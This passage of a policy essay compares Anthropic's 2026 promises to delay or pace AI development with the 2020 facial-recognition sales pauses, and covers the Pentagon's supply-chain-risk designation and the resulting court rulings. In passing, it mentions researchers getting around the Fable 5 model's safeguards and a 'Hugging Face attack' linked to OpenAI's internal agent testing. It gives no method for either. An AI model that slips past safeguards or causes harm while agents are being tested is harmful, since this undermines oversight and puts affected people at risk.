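| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Promise | Training and release of stronger models | Its safeguards catch up | Anthropic |
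| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Promise, in two situations | Development and release | It can argue that risk is contained or loses its lead; or it matches careful rivals | Anthropic |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Request | Nothing | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Promise on evaluators, otherwise a request | Nothing | Not applicable | Evaluators check, but cannot halt work |
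| Delayed pretraining, November 2026 | Promise | Training of one model | January 2027 or later | Anthropic |
| Waiting period, November 2026 | Promise, as an experiment | Use of a new model in research to make AI more capable | 14 days after training | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Request | Nothing until it passes | Set by the law | Government |

None of the promises in the table depends on Congress passing a law. The delay can end in January, and the waiting period can end after two weeks. Microsoft's pledge was different because it kept the company out of the police market for as long as Congress did not act.

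Amodei made another promise almost in passing. He called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the technology would bring great benefits, and because he believed Anthropic could build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he wrote. This condition is even looser than Microsoft's, which was a national law "grounded in human rights". Outsiders could have read such a law and argued about whether it qualified, but they cannot check what Anthropic's leaders believe.

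The voluntary steps are modest compared with Amodei's own goal of an extra year or two, which he had written could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of his waiting periods using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures depend on one speculative forecast, but the explanation for the small effect is sound.

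Other critics wanted a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### When the customer punishes the supplier

In 2020 President Trump only retweeted a call to punish Microsoft for its pledge not to sell facial recognition to police, but in 2026 his administration punished a supplier that restricted use of its technology.

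Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on access for "all lawful uses". According to its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that these two restrictions were unnecessary because existing laws and military policies already covered both issues.

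In early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two federal statutes, a label the government normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk reported that contractors could still use Claude in other work, and that other federal agencies could still use it after a California judge blocked a wider ban in March.

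Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On August 27, the federal court in California struck down one designation. It found that the statute covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, and that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other designation, made under a more broadly worded statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. The statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude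 to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but ruled that its motives did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The designation remained in force while Anthropic's request was pending.

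Anthropic argues that the ruling could apply to every government contractor. That may be an exaggeration, since the Pentagon must also find that the risk is significant and that no milder measure would work. But the majority's reading could cover many suppliers, because many software companies can change what their products do after selling them.

The ruling's reasoning would apply less easily to Amazon's police clause, because Amazon limits Rekognition by contract and has not altered the software to refuse police searches, while Anthropic builds some of its limits into Claude. If other courts follow this reasoning, a supplier may be safer with a restriction it cannot enforce technically, although customers can ignore that kind most easily. City police could not have punished Amazon this way in any case, because they buy separately and none of them can tell other companies to stop using Amazon's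 products.

Other suppliers, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to keep limits like Anthropic's, TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of the disputed uses but probably did not prevent the Pentagon from using other companies' AI for them.

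### Where the 2020 comparison holds

The clearest similarity to the facial recognition pauses is the concern about competitors. Anthropic's main argument for weakening its promise was nearly the same as Brad Smith's warning about a race to the bottom. Microsoft kept its pledge anyway, perhaps because it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

The conditions are also loosely defined in both cases. Anthropic's current policy depends on phrases such as "strong argument" and "significant lead", and the company decides what they mean. More precise wording would help outsiders judge the policy, but Axon's return to face matching on body cameras suggests that wording alone would not be enough.

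Congress has been slow to make rules for both facial recognition and advanced AI. In August 2026 the main federal arrangement for advanced AI was a voluntary framework for the government to examine models before release. The White House said it would keep the framework secret, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Several bills were pending. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further, so he opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

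But the government has intervened with AI developers even without a statute, whereas it largely left facial recognition vendors alone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after reports that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for nineteen days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A developer that waits for rules may therefore receive an unexpected order based on unpublished criteria.

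### Where it breaks down

The three companies earned very little from selling facial recognition to police, while advanced AI is the whole business of both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Amodei, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead. A developer that accepts such a delay has an incentive Microsoft lacked to lobby for a law, and Amodei's detailed proposals are consistent with that. It also has a much stronger reason to drop its promise. Anthropic's first pause commitment lasted less than two and a half years, while the police pauses have lasted more than six.

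Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the November delay, which suggests that investors did not see it as a disaster. One day's trading is weak evidence, since the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and the price could have risen for other reasons.

Stopping development is also different from stopping sales. Amazon could keep improving Rekognition without risking harm from police searches, as long as police could not use it. An AI developer can stop selling a model and still use it to write code and build its successor, which is one of the dangers that worries Amodei. A ban on sales would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing its agents inside the company.

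A pause in development is harder to verify than a pause in sales. A reporter can ask a sheriff's office whose software it uses, but only insiders can see whether a training run has stopped. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

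Replacing an AI developer that pauses may also take longer. Police could choose from many facial recognition vendors, but only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, and Alberto argues that two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate. If both stopped, nobody could immediately sell an equivalent. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally no more than six to twelve months behind, so even a joint American pause would have a limited effect unless China joined it or fell further behind.

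This advantage applies only to the most capable models. To replace Claude, the Pentagon needed only a good enough model without the two restrictions, and at least two American companies were willing to supply one.
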